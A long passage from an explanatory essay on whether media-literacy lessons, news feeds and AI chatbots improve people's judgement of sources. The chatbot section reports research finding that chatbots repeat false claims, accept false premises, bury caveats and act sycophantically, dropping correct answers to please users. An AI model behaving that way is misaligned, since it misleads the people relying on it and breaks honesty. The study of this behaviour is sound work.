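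Some evidence from Sweden suggests that learning alongside classmates is also not enough by itself. The short lessons that Uppsala University describes took place in ordinary classrooms, some as part of a school subject, and still had no lasting effect.

The length of the course is probably part of the explanation. In 2021, Badrinathan published a trial of a one-hour lesson with 1,224 people, also in Bihar. Trainers showed them how to use reverse image search and a fact-checking website, and corrected four false stories. About two weeks later, around the time of the 2019 general election, participants were no better on average at recognising false political stories. Supporters of the ruling party seemed to get worse at recognising falsehoods that suited their side.

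The one-hour lesson failed and the longer course succeeded in the same state, Bihar, so the state's poverty and poor internet access cannot by themselves explain the longer course's success. But the longer course also taught teenagers instead of adults and used examples about health instead of politics, so the comparison does not show whether its length made the difference.

Students in the later trial seemed to need to attend at least two classes to benefit at all, and three to benefit on most measures. But keen students tend to attend more classes and might have improved more anyway. Varying the number of classes at random would have been a much better test, but Amar and colleagues did not have the money to do it.

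Before this trial, Blair, Gottlieb and colleagues (2024), in *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation*, recommended short, "light-touch" lessons just before elections because they are cheaper to provide to large numbers of people. Such lessons may still be sensible for helping people through a single campaign, but less so for teaching a lasting skill.

The students' low starting point may have helped too, since a course can correct more false beliefs where there are more of them. In the untaught group, 55% believed that exorcism can cure snake bites. However, Amar and colleagues found no consistent difference in the effect between students with more and less scientific knowledge. Students in rich countries also have plenty of room to improve. In 2021, Joel Breakstone and colleagues reported a study in which they showed American high-school students an anonymous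 video that supposedly showed election fraud in the United States. The video was filmed in Russia, but about half the students thought it was strong evidence, and only three of more than 3,000 found its source.

The explanation most relevant to the pessimist's argument is that few of the Indian students had phones. Only 11.5% owned one, and 19% used the internet. After class, most went home to their families and neighbours, with no personalised feed to work against what they had learned. The average student spent about four and a half hours in these classes, so a short course can have an effect that lasts for months. But this doesn't test the pessimist's premise that lessons cannot outweigh daily exposure to such feeds, because these students had little of that exposure.

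Amar and colleagues found no consistent difference between students whose households had mobile internet and those whose households did not. This counts slightly against the idea that the course worked because students were offline, but a household with internet access usually shared one phone. A lack of phones cannot be the whole explanation, because other one-off lessons, including tips and inoculation, failed when researchers taught them face to face in similar places, according to Amar and colleagues. The lack of phones could still help to explain why the gains lasted.

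The closest equivalent for teenagers with internet access is a US study, *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021). High-school teachers in an urban district gave six one-hour lessons over three months, the same amount of class time as in Bihar. The 271 students who had the lessons improved more at judging online sources than 228 students in ordinary classes. So regular teachers can teach these students the skill, at least in the short term. But the researchers matched the two groups instead of assigning students at random, and a test at the end of the lessons cannot show whether the improvement lasted.

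A follow-on to the Indian trial could help explain its success. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the new trial compares two ways of teaching media literacy in Brazilian public schools to find out which works better and why. Berwald (2026) registered a separate Brazilian trial in April, *Lab-in-the-field experiment in Brazil*, which will track participants' browsing histories to see whether lessons change what people do outside the study. It mainly tests whether they seek out opposing political views, but the same method could show whether students look up a source without being asked.

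### Learning the method as well as the example

A class that investigates minimumwage.com needs to remember how it did so, and not only that a public relations firm was behind the website.

*Conversations After Lateral Reading* studied discussions in six American high-school classes during four lessons on lateral reading. The researchers analysed whether the discussions were about the particular examples or about knowledge and skills that students could use again. The study's subtitle recommends helping teachers focus on "process, not content".

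A more recent study, *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration* (2026), examines how students reason about both sources and claims during such lessons. Students can easily confuse the two. Suppose a dairy company pays for a web page that correctly states that milk contains calcium. One student finds out about the company and decides that the calcium claim must be false. Another confirms the claim on a hospital's website and decides that the page is trustworthy. Both have found a true fact and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. The company would mention calcium whether or not it was honest about everything else, so the second student has learned almost nothing about the source by confirming that one claim.

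A multiple-choice test could miss both mistakes. Asked whether the page is reliable, the first student might correctly answer "no" but go on rejecting true claims for bad reasons. A teacher who asks students to explain their answers might notice this. Such discussion takes time, which may be one reason a course can achieve more than a list of tips.

### National curricula

Many governments have adopted media-literacy lessons without waiting for this evidence. Finland has long taught media literacy in schools, and New Jersey was the first US state to require it from kindergarten onwards. Amar and colleagues write that, before their own trial, nobody had rigorously tested how sustained classroom courses like these affect misinformation. Fendt and colleagues' review includes 27 multi-session courses, but the studies examined particular courses rather than a national policy.

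The Media Literacy Index, a ranking of European countries by the Open Society Institute in Sofia, combines figures on press freedom, school test results, university education, trust in other people and participation in politics online, but does not test whether anyone can judge a source. People often cite Finland's regular first place as proof that media-literacy lessons work. However, Finland does well on most of these measures and would probably rank near the top even if its schools had never taught media literacy.

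Comparing students' test results cannot settle whether media-literacy lessons work. The OECD's 2018 PISA tests of 15-year-olds included a task on telling facts from opinions. Students tended to do better in countries where more of them said that school had taught them to recognise biased information. But those countries may also have had better newspapers, or parents who talked about the news more, which could explain the difference.

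Even a large lead on a good test might have nothing to do with a country's lessons. Suppose Finnish students score 70 on a test of source evaluation and students in another country score 60. If the scores were 65 and 55 before Finland introduced its lessons, the lessons have not increased its ten-point lead. A government could learn much more by introducing lessons in some randomly chosen districts a year before the rest, and testing students in both groups during that year.

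Cost need not prevent a large programme. Amar and colleagues estimate that their course would cost about $4.84 per student, or less than $1 if existing public-school teachers taught it and the government did not pay the start-up costs again. But the researchers had avoided using those teachers because they were overburdened and often absent, so the cheaper version might not work as well. John Marshall, a political scientist at Columbia University who was not one of the study's authors, told Stanford Social Innovation Review that it may be hard to persuade governments to adopt such a course if politicians benefit from misinformation.

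A nationwide experiment in French high schools is a better guide to what to expect in a rich country. *Making Teenagers Read Newspapers* (Briole, Cage and Prat, 2026) tested media education and free access to news. Each improved students' media-literacy skills, by between 0.08 and 0.26 standard deviations. These effects are modest, but they come from a country where most teenagers have phones. They were larger when the teacher had experience of media education, which suggests that governments should train teachers before requiring them to give the lessons.

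The students with free access read much more news. Nearly a year later, the proportion with a paid subscription had risen by 8 percentage points. In deprived schools, students' knowledge of the news also increased, closing 45% to 70% of the initial gap with other students. So the French students could become better at judging news partly by reading more of it.

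## Informational diet: what daily exposure teaches

After a media-literacy course, a student goes back to her usual informational diet, meaning everything she reads, watches and hears. The second half of the pessimist's fifth premise is that this daily exposure outweighs what she learned in class. Researchers have paid people to watch different channels and have rearranged their feeds. Some of these changes affected what people knew and whom they trusted, but the experiments do not show that an ordinary diet undoes what people learn in a course.

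### Hours in class and hours online

A course as long as the one in Bihar takes six hours over 14 weeks. The average teenager spends eight hours a day online, according to the education researcher Sam Wineburg in Genetic Literacy Project's *Social media gullibility*. That adds up to 784 hours online during the course, about 130 times as long as in class. Even if only a quarter of that time goes on feeds, it comes to 196 hours, or about 33 hours for every hour of teaching.

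Hours are a poor measure of what people learn, so these figures are less discouraging for teachers than they look. A learner driver finds out in a minute what a red light means and can stop at red lights for the next fifty years. A pupil who has learned to ask who profits from a health claim can ask it about every health claim she sees. If she sees 20 a week and remembers to ask about a quarter of them, she will have asked 70 times by the end of the 14 weeks, and some of her time in the feed will have been practice. If she never thinks of the question outside the classroom, a longer course may not help her either.

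Students who are online all day can still benefit from short lessons. Wineburg describes an American government course at Georgia State University that included 150 minutes of lessons in checking sources. The scores of 3,488 students rose by 18% between the start and end of the course, though some of the rise may have come from taking the test a second time.

In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) tested whether heavy social media users are worse at telling true claims from false ones, as we would expect if hours in a feed wore down people's judgement. They surveyed one group of Americans five times around the 2020 election and another group seven times during the COVID-19 pandemic. Before each survey, they turned stories that had spread widely on social media into true and false statements. Tracking software recorded how long most participants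 spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube.

Participants scored about 0.75 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the tracking data, people who spent more time on any of the four platforms were no worse at the task. This is evidence against the idea that feeds do widespread damage to judgement, but the data end in June 2021, before convincing AI video was common. They also measure time rather than content, so an hour of chemistry lectures on YouTube counts the same as an hour of videos about miracle cures.

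### Repetition

People can pick up a false belief from a feed without hearing any argument for it. In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session, and the students came to believe these more, whether they were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

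Knowing the facts only partly protects people from the effect of repeated false statements. Lisa Fazio and colleagues (2015) showed people statements such as the claim that Scots wear a short pleated skirt called a sari. Statements seemed truer to people who had read them before, even if they knew the right answer. Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand (2018) found the same effect with fake news headlines, including those labelled as disputed by fact-checkers. However, repetition did not make a statement as absurd as "the Earth is a perfect square" seem truer.

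Repetition makes true claims more believable too, so its effect on discernment depends on which claims a person keeps seeing. Suppose repetition makes a claim seem 0.2 standard deviations truer in the bell-curve model used earlier. Before her evening class, the woman whose father has cancer accepted 70% of true claims and 40% of false ones. If she kept seeing both kinds, she would accept 77% of the true claims and 48% of the false ones, and the 30-point gap would hardly change. If only the false claims were repeated, the gap would shrink to 22 points. Someone who runs dozens of accounts like Dr Gómez's can supply that repetition alone.

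Nadia Brashier and colleagues (2020) found that repetition no longer made false statements seem truer if people had judged their accuracy on first reading, provided they knew enough to spot the mistake. Teaching students to question a claim the first time they see it could therefore protect them through many later encounters with it.

### Kind and wicked environments

Daily life could teach people to judge sources if they regularly found out which sources had been right. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) distinguishes the setting where people acquire information from the setting where they use it. A learning environment is kind if the two match closely and wicked if they do not. Experience can make people skilful in a kind environment, but in a wicked one it may make them confident without improving their skill.

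Robin Hogarth illustrated how experience can mislead with a story about a physician in New York in the early twentieth century. The physician was famous for recognising typhoid before the symptoms were clear. He went round the ward feeling patients' tongues, and those he picked out nearly always developed the disease a week or two later. But he was spreading it himself with his unwashed hands. Each new case seemed to confirm his skill, so more experience could only make him more confident in a useless method.

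Most people get a mixture of kind and wicked feedback about the sources they use.

| Source | What people find out | When | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | Whether it rained | The next day | Very little |
| Car mechanic | Whether the car starts | The same day | The car may not have needed every repair |
| Restaurant review | Whether they liked the meal | The same evening | Tastes differ |
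| Seller of a cold remedy | Whether the cold went away | Within about a week or two | Most colds go away anyway |
| Promoter of a diet to prevent cancer | Whether they got cancer | Decades later, if at all | Nobody knows what would have happened on another diet |
| Report from a foreign war | Usually nothing directly | Often never | Any correction comes from another source |

The cold remedy shows that feedback can be quick and frequent but still worthless. If 90% of colds clear up within ten days whatever people take, a customer who takes a useless remedy for ten colds will see it "work" about nine times.

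Feeds are also a poor place to learn about reliability because they respond to what a person watches. If the woman watches several videos about fruit and tumours, the software will probably show her more of them. She may then think that a great many people believe in the cure, when she, like the physician, has produced the evidence herself, in her case by watching the earlier videos.

People who post get plenty of feedback, but mostly about whether their posts attracted attention. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From Likes to Trusts*, argue that likes reward interesting posts even when the posts are inaccurate, so sharing them can become a habit. They propose a Trust button, and their experiments suggest that users would press it more often for accurate posts. The button would still reward false claims that many users already believe.

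An experiment with a miniature social network suggests that posts that attract attention can mislead readers. In *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026), nearly 500 people reacted to short arguments about political and social topics. About 1,000 others then reported their beliefs before and after seeing feeds that the researchers had built from these posts in different ways. Readers found posts with high engagement interesting and insightful, but these posts tended to leave them with less accurate beliefs. Feeds built to improve accuracy did so on some topics. The effects varied considerably by topic, and the researchers tested beliefs straight after reading, so the experiment cannot show whether the effects last.

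### Fox viewers who watched CNN

In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News to watch its rival CNN. They found the viewers using data from internet-connected televisions (Picot, *Priority Theme Spotlight*). The 763 participants watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week. A random 40% could earn $15 an hour for watching CNN during prime time over nearly four weeks. To get the money, they had to answer questions about the programmes, and they got an average of 12.4 out of 15 right. They watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week, according to *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022).

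The new diet changed their beliefs about events. CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) reports that they were 13 percentage points less likely than the unpaid group to think that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden won the election. They were also 11 points less likely to prioritise containing violent protesters over dealing with the coronavirus. Their political attitudes changed less. Ratings of Donald Trump fell by 3 points on a feeling thermometer, and the new diet had no effect on how they voted.

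Participants also learned about Fox as a source. They agreed less, by 0.20 standard deviations, that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad. Viewers draw conclusions from what a channel leaves out, so this belief affects what they infer from its silence. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the president has made a serious mistake, and believes that Fox would report such a mistake 90% of the time. If Fox says nothing, he should lower his estimate to 9%. If he learns that Fox would report it just 30% of the time, he should lower his estimate only to 41%.

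Watching only CNN would also leave a viewer with gaps. Kalla said that Fox covered the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements between Israel and several Arab states, about fifteen times as much as CNN did. A viewer can notice omissions like these only by watching more than one channel.

Participants learned from CNN but did not come to like it. *Classification testing* (2026), which reanalyses 32 measures from the experiment, classes the effects on favourable views of CNN and of the media in general as negligible. One index of trust in CNN, from surveys during the month, did rise. In a different experiment, people used an online news site for a week while researchers varied how much each side's outlets appeared. *Partisan media effects beyond one-shot experimental designs* (2022) reports that Democrats who saw more from the other side's outlets became less convinced that Fox was unfair. Republicans'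 views of the liberal channel MSNBC did not shift in the same way.

Two months after the CNN experiment, participants had almost completely returned to their old viewing habits and opinions. This is some of the best evidence for the pessimistic view, because it suggests that people's usual news diet can replace what they have recently learned. Some of the fading could also be ordinary forgetting, since much of what participants learned concerned news from the month of the experiment.

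The Fox viewers watched roughly 22 hours of CNN over the month, about five times as long as the average student in Bihar spent in class, yet the benefits in Bihar lasted longer. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the students were learning to judge claims and few of them had a phone, while the Fox viewers were committed partisans who went back to Fox. Still, the difference shows that hours of exposure are a poor guide to how long the effects will last.

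### Changing the feeds of Facebook, YouTube and X

During the same election campaign, researchers working with Meta changed the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced what users saw from sources on their own side (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*). Another team removed reshared posts (reported by Princeton SPIA, 2023). Researchers also put the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) and removed political advertisements (*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*).

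| Change | People studied | Effect on knowledge | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a third less from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | No measurable effect on belief in false claims | None measurable |
| No reshared posts for three months | A random subset of 23,000 on Facebook | News knowledge fell | None found |
| Newest posts first | Users of Facebook and Instagram | None found | No significant fall in polarisation |
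| No political advertisements for six weeks | 36,906 on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram | None found | None found |

The users without reshared posts saw less content from untrustworthy sources, but they also saw less political news of every kind and ended up knowing less. Cleaning up a feed can therefore reduce people's true beliefs more than their false ones. By contrast, Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* reports that putting the newest posts first raised the share of Facebook content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds, yet people's knowledge of the news did not measurably change.

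These results suggest that adjusting one feed for a few months is unlikely to fix people's beliefs. They also count against the pessimistic view that daily exposure is very powerful, since such large changes to it should then have had clearer effects. However, participants still had television, friends and other apps, and had already used Facebook for years. The studies also measured what people believed more than how well they could evaluate an unfamiliar source.

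Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned users of X to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move them back. Users had started following conservative activists whom the algorithm showed them, and they kept following them after it was switched off. This suggests that exposure can have a lasting effect by changing which sources people choose, even if they forget most of the posts.

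Short exposure to slanted video recommendations had little effect on political attitudes in four experiments (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). The 8,883 participants used an imitation of YouTube for 15 to 30 minutes. In three of the experiments, they watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose the next one from four recommendations. Some people got three recommendations that took the same side as the last video, while others got two from each side. The slanted recommendations did change what people watched. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that half an hour is far too short to represent years of use.

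The longest of these trials, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), ran for six months around the 2024 election. It used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, and tested five methods, such as promoting posts that would appeal to both parties or adding news from 95 credible outlets.

On average, the new feeds reduced the difference between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. They also increased trust in other people by 1.7 points. None of the five methods had a significant effect on news knowledge, including the one that added news, which could make up as much as 15% of the feed. The final survey took place while the new feeds were still running, so the trial shows effects after several months but not whether they would last once the feeds ended. The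 extension also worked only on computers, so participants could still see their usual feeds on their phones.

### Following news organisations and following creators

Adding news worked better in a trial in France and Germany. *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* (Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak, 2025) studied 3,395 Instagram and WhatsApp users. It asked some participants to follow two reliable news organisations for two weeks with notifications on, while others followed accounts about cooking, cinema or art.

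People who started following news answered 0.12 more questions correctly in a current affairs quiz, or about one extra correct answer for every eight people. They also became slightly better at telling true news stories from false ones, and their trust in the news rose by 0.13 points on a six-point scale. Following news had no significant effect on how they felt about political parties. The gains in knowledge were larger among people who did everything the researchers asked.

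Participants' discernment improved because they believed more true stories, not because they rejected more false ones. This is valuable, but it may not reflect skill in evaluating sources. Someone who has already read about an election result on a broadcaster's account can recognise a headline about it from memory, without evaluating who published it. The second survey came at the end of the two weeks, so it did not measure how long the benefits lasted.

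People can also come to trust a source without testing its reliability. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and encouraged some of them to follow five online creators from August to December 2024. Some groups got left-leaning creators, who posted either mainly about politics or usually about subjects such as food and fashion and only occasionally about policy. Another group got creators who almost never mentioned politics. Every two weeks, some participants could earn $20 by answering quizzes about their creators' posts.

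The participants who took these quizzes watched an average of 11 to 15 videos by each creator. They learned more about politics, even if their creators did not discuss it, perhaps because they spent about 10% more time on social media. Those who followed the left-leaning creators adopted more liberal views, while those who followed the non-political ones became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues think this second group saw more right-leaning posts because they were using social media more. The differences in attitudes were about 0.1 standard deviations just before the election and smaller in January, although effects on which causes people donated to remained.

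Participants rated the lifestyle creators as more informative and trustworthy, and those who felt closest to their creators changed their views the most. Participants also kept watching the political and lifestyle creators after the payments stopped. A fraudster could earn the same kind of trust by posting recipes for six months before recommending a supplement.

### Combining a lesson with a new diet

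None of the experiments so far gave people a lesson and changed their diet at the same time. A trial during the 2022 French presidential election, reported in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024), came closer. The researchers recruited 2,246 Facebook users and offered about half of them €80 to deactivate their accounts for several weeks. Of these, 570 also received four short messages. One gave advice on dealing with misinformation, such as cross-checking what they read, and the others covered addiction, privacy and civility.

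Participants judged six true headlines from the past week and six invented ones. Those who left Facebook did worse, and Arceneaux and colleagues found little evidence that the messages helped them become better informed. Political and social polarisation did not change overall. But a few messages amount to very little teaching, and only a little over a third of those who had agreed to leave Facebook reported not checking their feed at all.

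The French trial also had no group that kept Facebook and received the messages, which it would need to test the pessimist's claim. Participants either kept Facebook without messages, left without messages or left with them. The trial therefore cannot show whether the messages would have worked better or worse alongside people's usual informational diet.

The Bihar trial offers only a hint about whether daily exposure weakens a lesson, because the course worked about as well in households with mobile internet as in those without it. Researchers could also put lessons in the feed itself. In *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, Wertz, Babińska and colleagues (2026) used Instagram advertisements to show factual material, including some on media literacy, to people who do not follow the news. They report gains in belief accuracy across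 48 field studies. These results show that a feed can carry useful material, but not whether the rest of the feed weakens a lesson.

The claim that daily exposure outweighs lessons is therefore largely untested. A proper test would need four groups, covering each combination of lesson or no lesson and changed or unchanged information diet. Researchers would then compare the lesson's effect on people who kept their usual diet with its effect on those who changed it.

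Whether researchers can afford such a trial depends on how strong the pessimist's claim is. Suppose that 1,000 people are enough to detect a lesson's average effect of 5 points. The margin of error for the difference in the lesson's effect between the two diets would be twice as large, because each diet's effect is estimated from only 500 people and both estimates contain error. If the usual diet wiped out the lesson's effect, the effect might be 0 points with the usual diet and 10 with the changed one. That difference is twice the average effect, so 1,000 people would still be enough. But if the usual diet only weakened the effect, giving 3.75 points with the usual diet and 6.25 with the changed one, the difference would be just 2.5 points and researchers would need about 16,000 people.

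A group of schools could test the pessimist's strongest claim without an enormous budget. They could teach lateral reading in half their classes, chosen at random, and ask half the pupils in every class to follow two reliable news accounts, as Altay and colleagues did. A year later, they could ask all the pupils to evaluate websites that neither their teachers nor those accounts had mentioned.

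## Delegated checking: asking an AI system whether something is true

A pupil who has to evaluate an unfamiliar website can now ask a chatbot to do it. The pessimist's sixth premise is that AI systems that check for people do not teach them to check. The main experiment on this question supports the premise, although it was small and had no control group. But losing the skill would matter less if AI systems were good enough for people to rely on them to check.

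### The case for delegation

We accept that patients rely on doctors to diagnose them and that newspaper readers rely on editors to check witnesses' accounts. Both groups end up better informed than they would by their own efforts. An AI assistant might help people in the same way with everyday claims.

Mike Caulfield, who devised SIFT, now prefers to start with an AI tool when he needs sources on an unfamiliar subject, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). One advantage is that chatbots can read many languages. Caulfield recalls a chatbot finding and summarising a Turkish source for him, the only one that had debunked a particular conspiracy theory.

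Suppose the woman whose father has cancer judges 70% of health claims correctly by herself, and an assistant judges 90% correctly. If she always accepts its answer, she will be right about 90% of the claims she asks about, even if her own accuracy later falls to 55%.

Asking an AI assistant whether something is true works only if the assistant is more accurate than the person asking. She also has to notice its most serious mistakes, since one bad answer about chemotherapy could outweigh many good ones. Its answers also must not depend on what she already believes, because an assistant that always agreed with her would be wrong whenever she was.

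### How accurate the answers are

Chatbots have become good at finding facts in the news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from stories that BBC News had just published in six languages. Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, xAI's Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0%. Companies have since released newer models.

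When Suzgun and colleagues removed the five answer options, which real users rarely provide, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points on average. It was also about 10 points lower in Hindi than in any other language. The models could read Hindi well, but they often relied on English-language pages that gave different details. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) gives the example of a BBC Hindi report that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. One model found an English page that put the figure at 10–12%, and answered 10%. More than 70% of all errors came from using the wrong page or failing to find a relevant one.

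NPR's test was closer to what people do when they check a rumour. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, took 15 false stories that had spread in the interests of Russia, China or Iran. They asked six chatbots about each story twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true. For example, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

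NPR also compared chatbots with search engines. It counted a chatbot as failing if it never challenged the story, and a search engine as failing if every relevant result on the first page repeated the story. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links.

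Journalists who assess whole answers find more to criticise. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) had journalists in 18 countries assess more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem, which could be poor sourcing rather than a factual error, in 45% of the answers, and major inaccuracies in 20%. The EBU also reports that the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between two rounds of BBC testing, which suggests the systems were improving.

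In NewsGuard's audits, leading chatbots gave more right answers as well as more wrong ones in August 2025 than a year earlier, because they had stopped declining to answer. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that they repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18%, while the share of questions they failed to answer fell from 31% to zero. The remaining responses, which debunked the claim, therefore rose from 51% to 65%.

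These rates also vary widely between audits. Chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time in NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), a month before the 35% result, and more than 28% of the time in January 2026, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The January audit used only ten claims, so a single claim that every chatbot repeated would have added ten percentage points to the rate.

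Together, these tests suggest that a good chatbot is more accurate than most people would be after a quick search, at least on subjects that reliable sources have covered. But its accuracy depends heavily on how people ask.

### Questions that contain the answer

People who believe a claim often build it into their question. The woman might ask a chatbot why the four fruits starve tumours, instead of whether they do. Suzgun and colleagues tested this kind of question by changing one fact in each of their questions about American and Canadian news. Four models that had answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions correctly answered only 19% (GPT-5) to 70% (Grok 4) of the altered ones correctly.

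Models that noticed a false detail did not always give the right answer. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 pointed out 59% but answered 70% of the questions correctly, because it often found the correct facts anyway.

A related problem is sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users at the expense of sound judgement. In 2025, Aaron Fanous and colleagues challenged answers that ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had given to medical and mathematical questions. The models changed their answers to agree with the challenge in 58.2% of cases, which *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites as evidence that sycophancy is common. But they replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases, and in 43.5% they corrected a wrong answer.

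Sycophancy makes an assistant's agreement weaker evidence, but it can make its disagreement stronger evidence. Suppose that when a user asks neutrally, an assistant answers "true" for 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. An answer of "true" should then multiply her odds that the claim is true by nine, and an answer of "false" should divide them by nine. If she first says she believes the claim, the assistant answers "true" for 97% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so its agreement should multiply the odds by only about three. But it now answers "false" for 70% of false claims and only 3% of true ones, so its disagreement should divide the odds by about 23.

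A user can therefore learn more by keeping her opinion to herself, although a chatbot with access to earlier conversations may already have it. Caulfield suggests asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again and summarise it, which he says usually produces a better answer. This is safer than telling the chatbot it is wrong, because it doesn't reveal which answer the user wants.

Companies may struggle to remove sycophancy, partly because people like it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes research in which users rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use them again. In a 2026 *Nature* study listed in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher reported that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

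Reducing sycophancy is also technically difficult, because models need to take some notice of what users tell them if users are to correct their mistakes. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed a tiny set of weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) that supported sycophancy. The models became less sycophantic, but also less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. More encouragingly, when a source that seemed reliable contradicted the user, the models sided with the source more often than with the user.

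### Whether users notice mistakes

Many people already trust AI answers. Which?, a British consumer organisation, surveyed 4,189 UK adults in September 2025. About half of those who used AI trusted its information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did two-thirds of frequent users. That trust may be sensible if the answers are usually right, but it leaves people open to being misled when they are wrong.

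*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond when an AI answer is wrong. The researchers asked 261 people to search the web and answer one of three medical questions, such as whether traction (a stretching treatment) helps low back pain. One group saw ordinary search results. A second group also saw a summary from an AI that the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer.

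Of those shown ordinary search results, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those shown the misleading AI summary. The questions were yes-or-no, so the second group did worse than chance. There were search results below the summary, but only 64% of the second group opened any, compared with 85% of the first. The experiment suggests that many people will follow an AI summary that is wrong, though it does not show how often AI summaries are wrong.

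Chatbots sometimes put warnings about weak evidence where users may not see them. When NPR asked Meta AI about a false story concerning Ukrainian soldiers in France, the chatbot began by attributing the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It did not mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph of its answer.

According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, people follow incorrect automated advice because they miss the signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. Even if its judgement is generally better, following it can be a mistake in a particular case.

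### A month with a fact-checking chatbot

An accurate assistant might teach people something while it checks for them. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested this at the MIT Media Lab. They recruited 105 people in the United States and Britain, of whom 67 completed the study and passed its attention checks.

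Participants took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether four headlines with pictures were real news or AI-made fakes. They then discussed each item with a chatbot for up to nine rounds and judged it again. Finally, they judged four new items without help. The researchers built the chatbot with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google search, and instructed it to persuade people of the correct answer.

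After participants talked with the chatbot, their accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points. Those who had been wrong changed their answer 81% of the time, while those who had been right almost never did. But participants did not get better at judging items without AI help.

| Unassisted judgements | Change in accuracy from first session to last, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Before using the chatbot that day | −6.8 (not statistically significant) |
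| New items, straight after using the chatbot | −15.3 |
| New fake items only | About −26, from the trend across sessions |
| New real items only | About −3, from the trend across sessions (not statistically significant) |

Participants became worse at recognising fakes but no better at recognising real news. If they had only become more trusting, they would have accepted more of the real items too. Their discernment therefore seems to have fallen, at least for items they judged straight after using the chatbot.

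Many participants did not feel that their performance was declining. Rani and colleagues describe 18 of the 67 (27%) as "progressive learners", who were sceptical of the chatbot at first but grew more confident that it was helping them. By the end, one said the chatbot had taught them to look for a story in several credible sources, which is good advice. Rani and colleagues contrast this group's confidence with the decline in performance, but the decline is an average for all 67 participants, so some of these 18 may really have improved.

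Another 14 participants came to depend more on the chatbot. One admitted to having been "fairly passive" while it checked the stories.

### How much the decline proves

The study had no group that judged the same items without a chatbot, so it cannot show that the chatbot caused the decline. The fakes in the last session might have been harder, or participants might have lost interest by then. Tiredness at the end of a session cannot explain the decline by itself, because they would have been tired at the end of the first session too.

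The study also used only 49 items, and each person judged just two new fakes without help at the end of each session. The 67 participants made at most 134 such judgements per session, so a few unusually convincing pictures could have noticeably affected the results.

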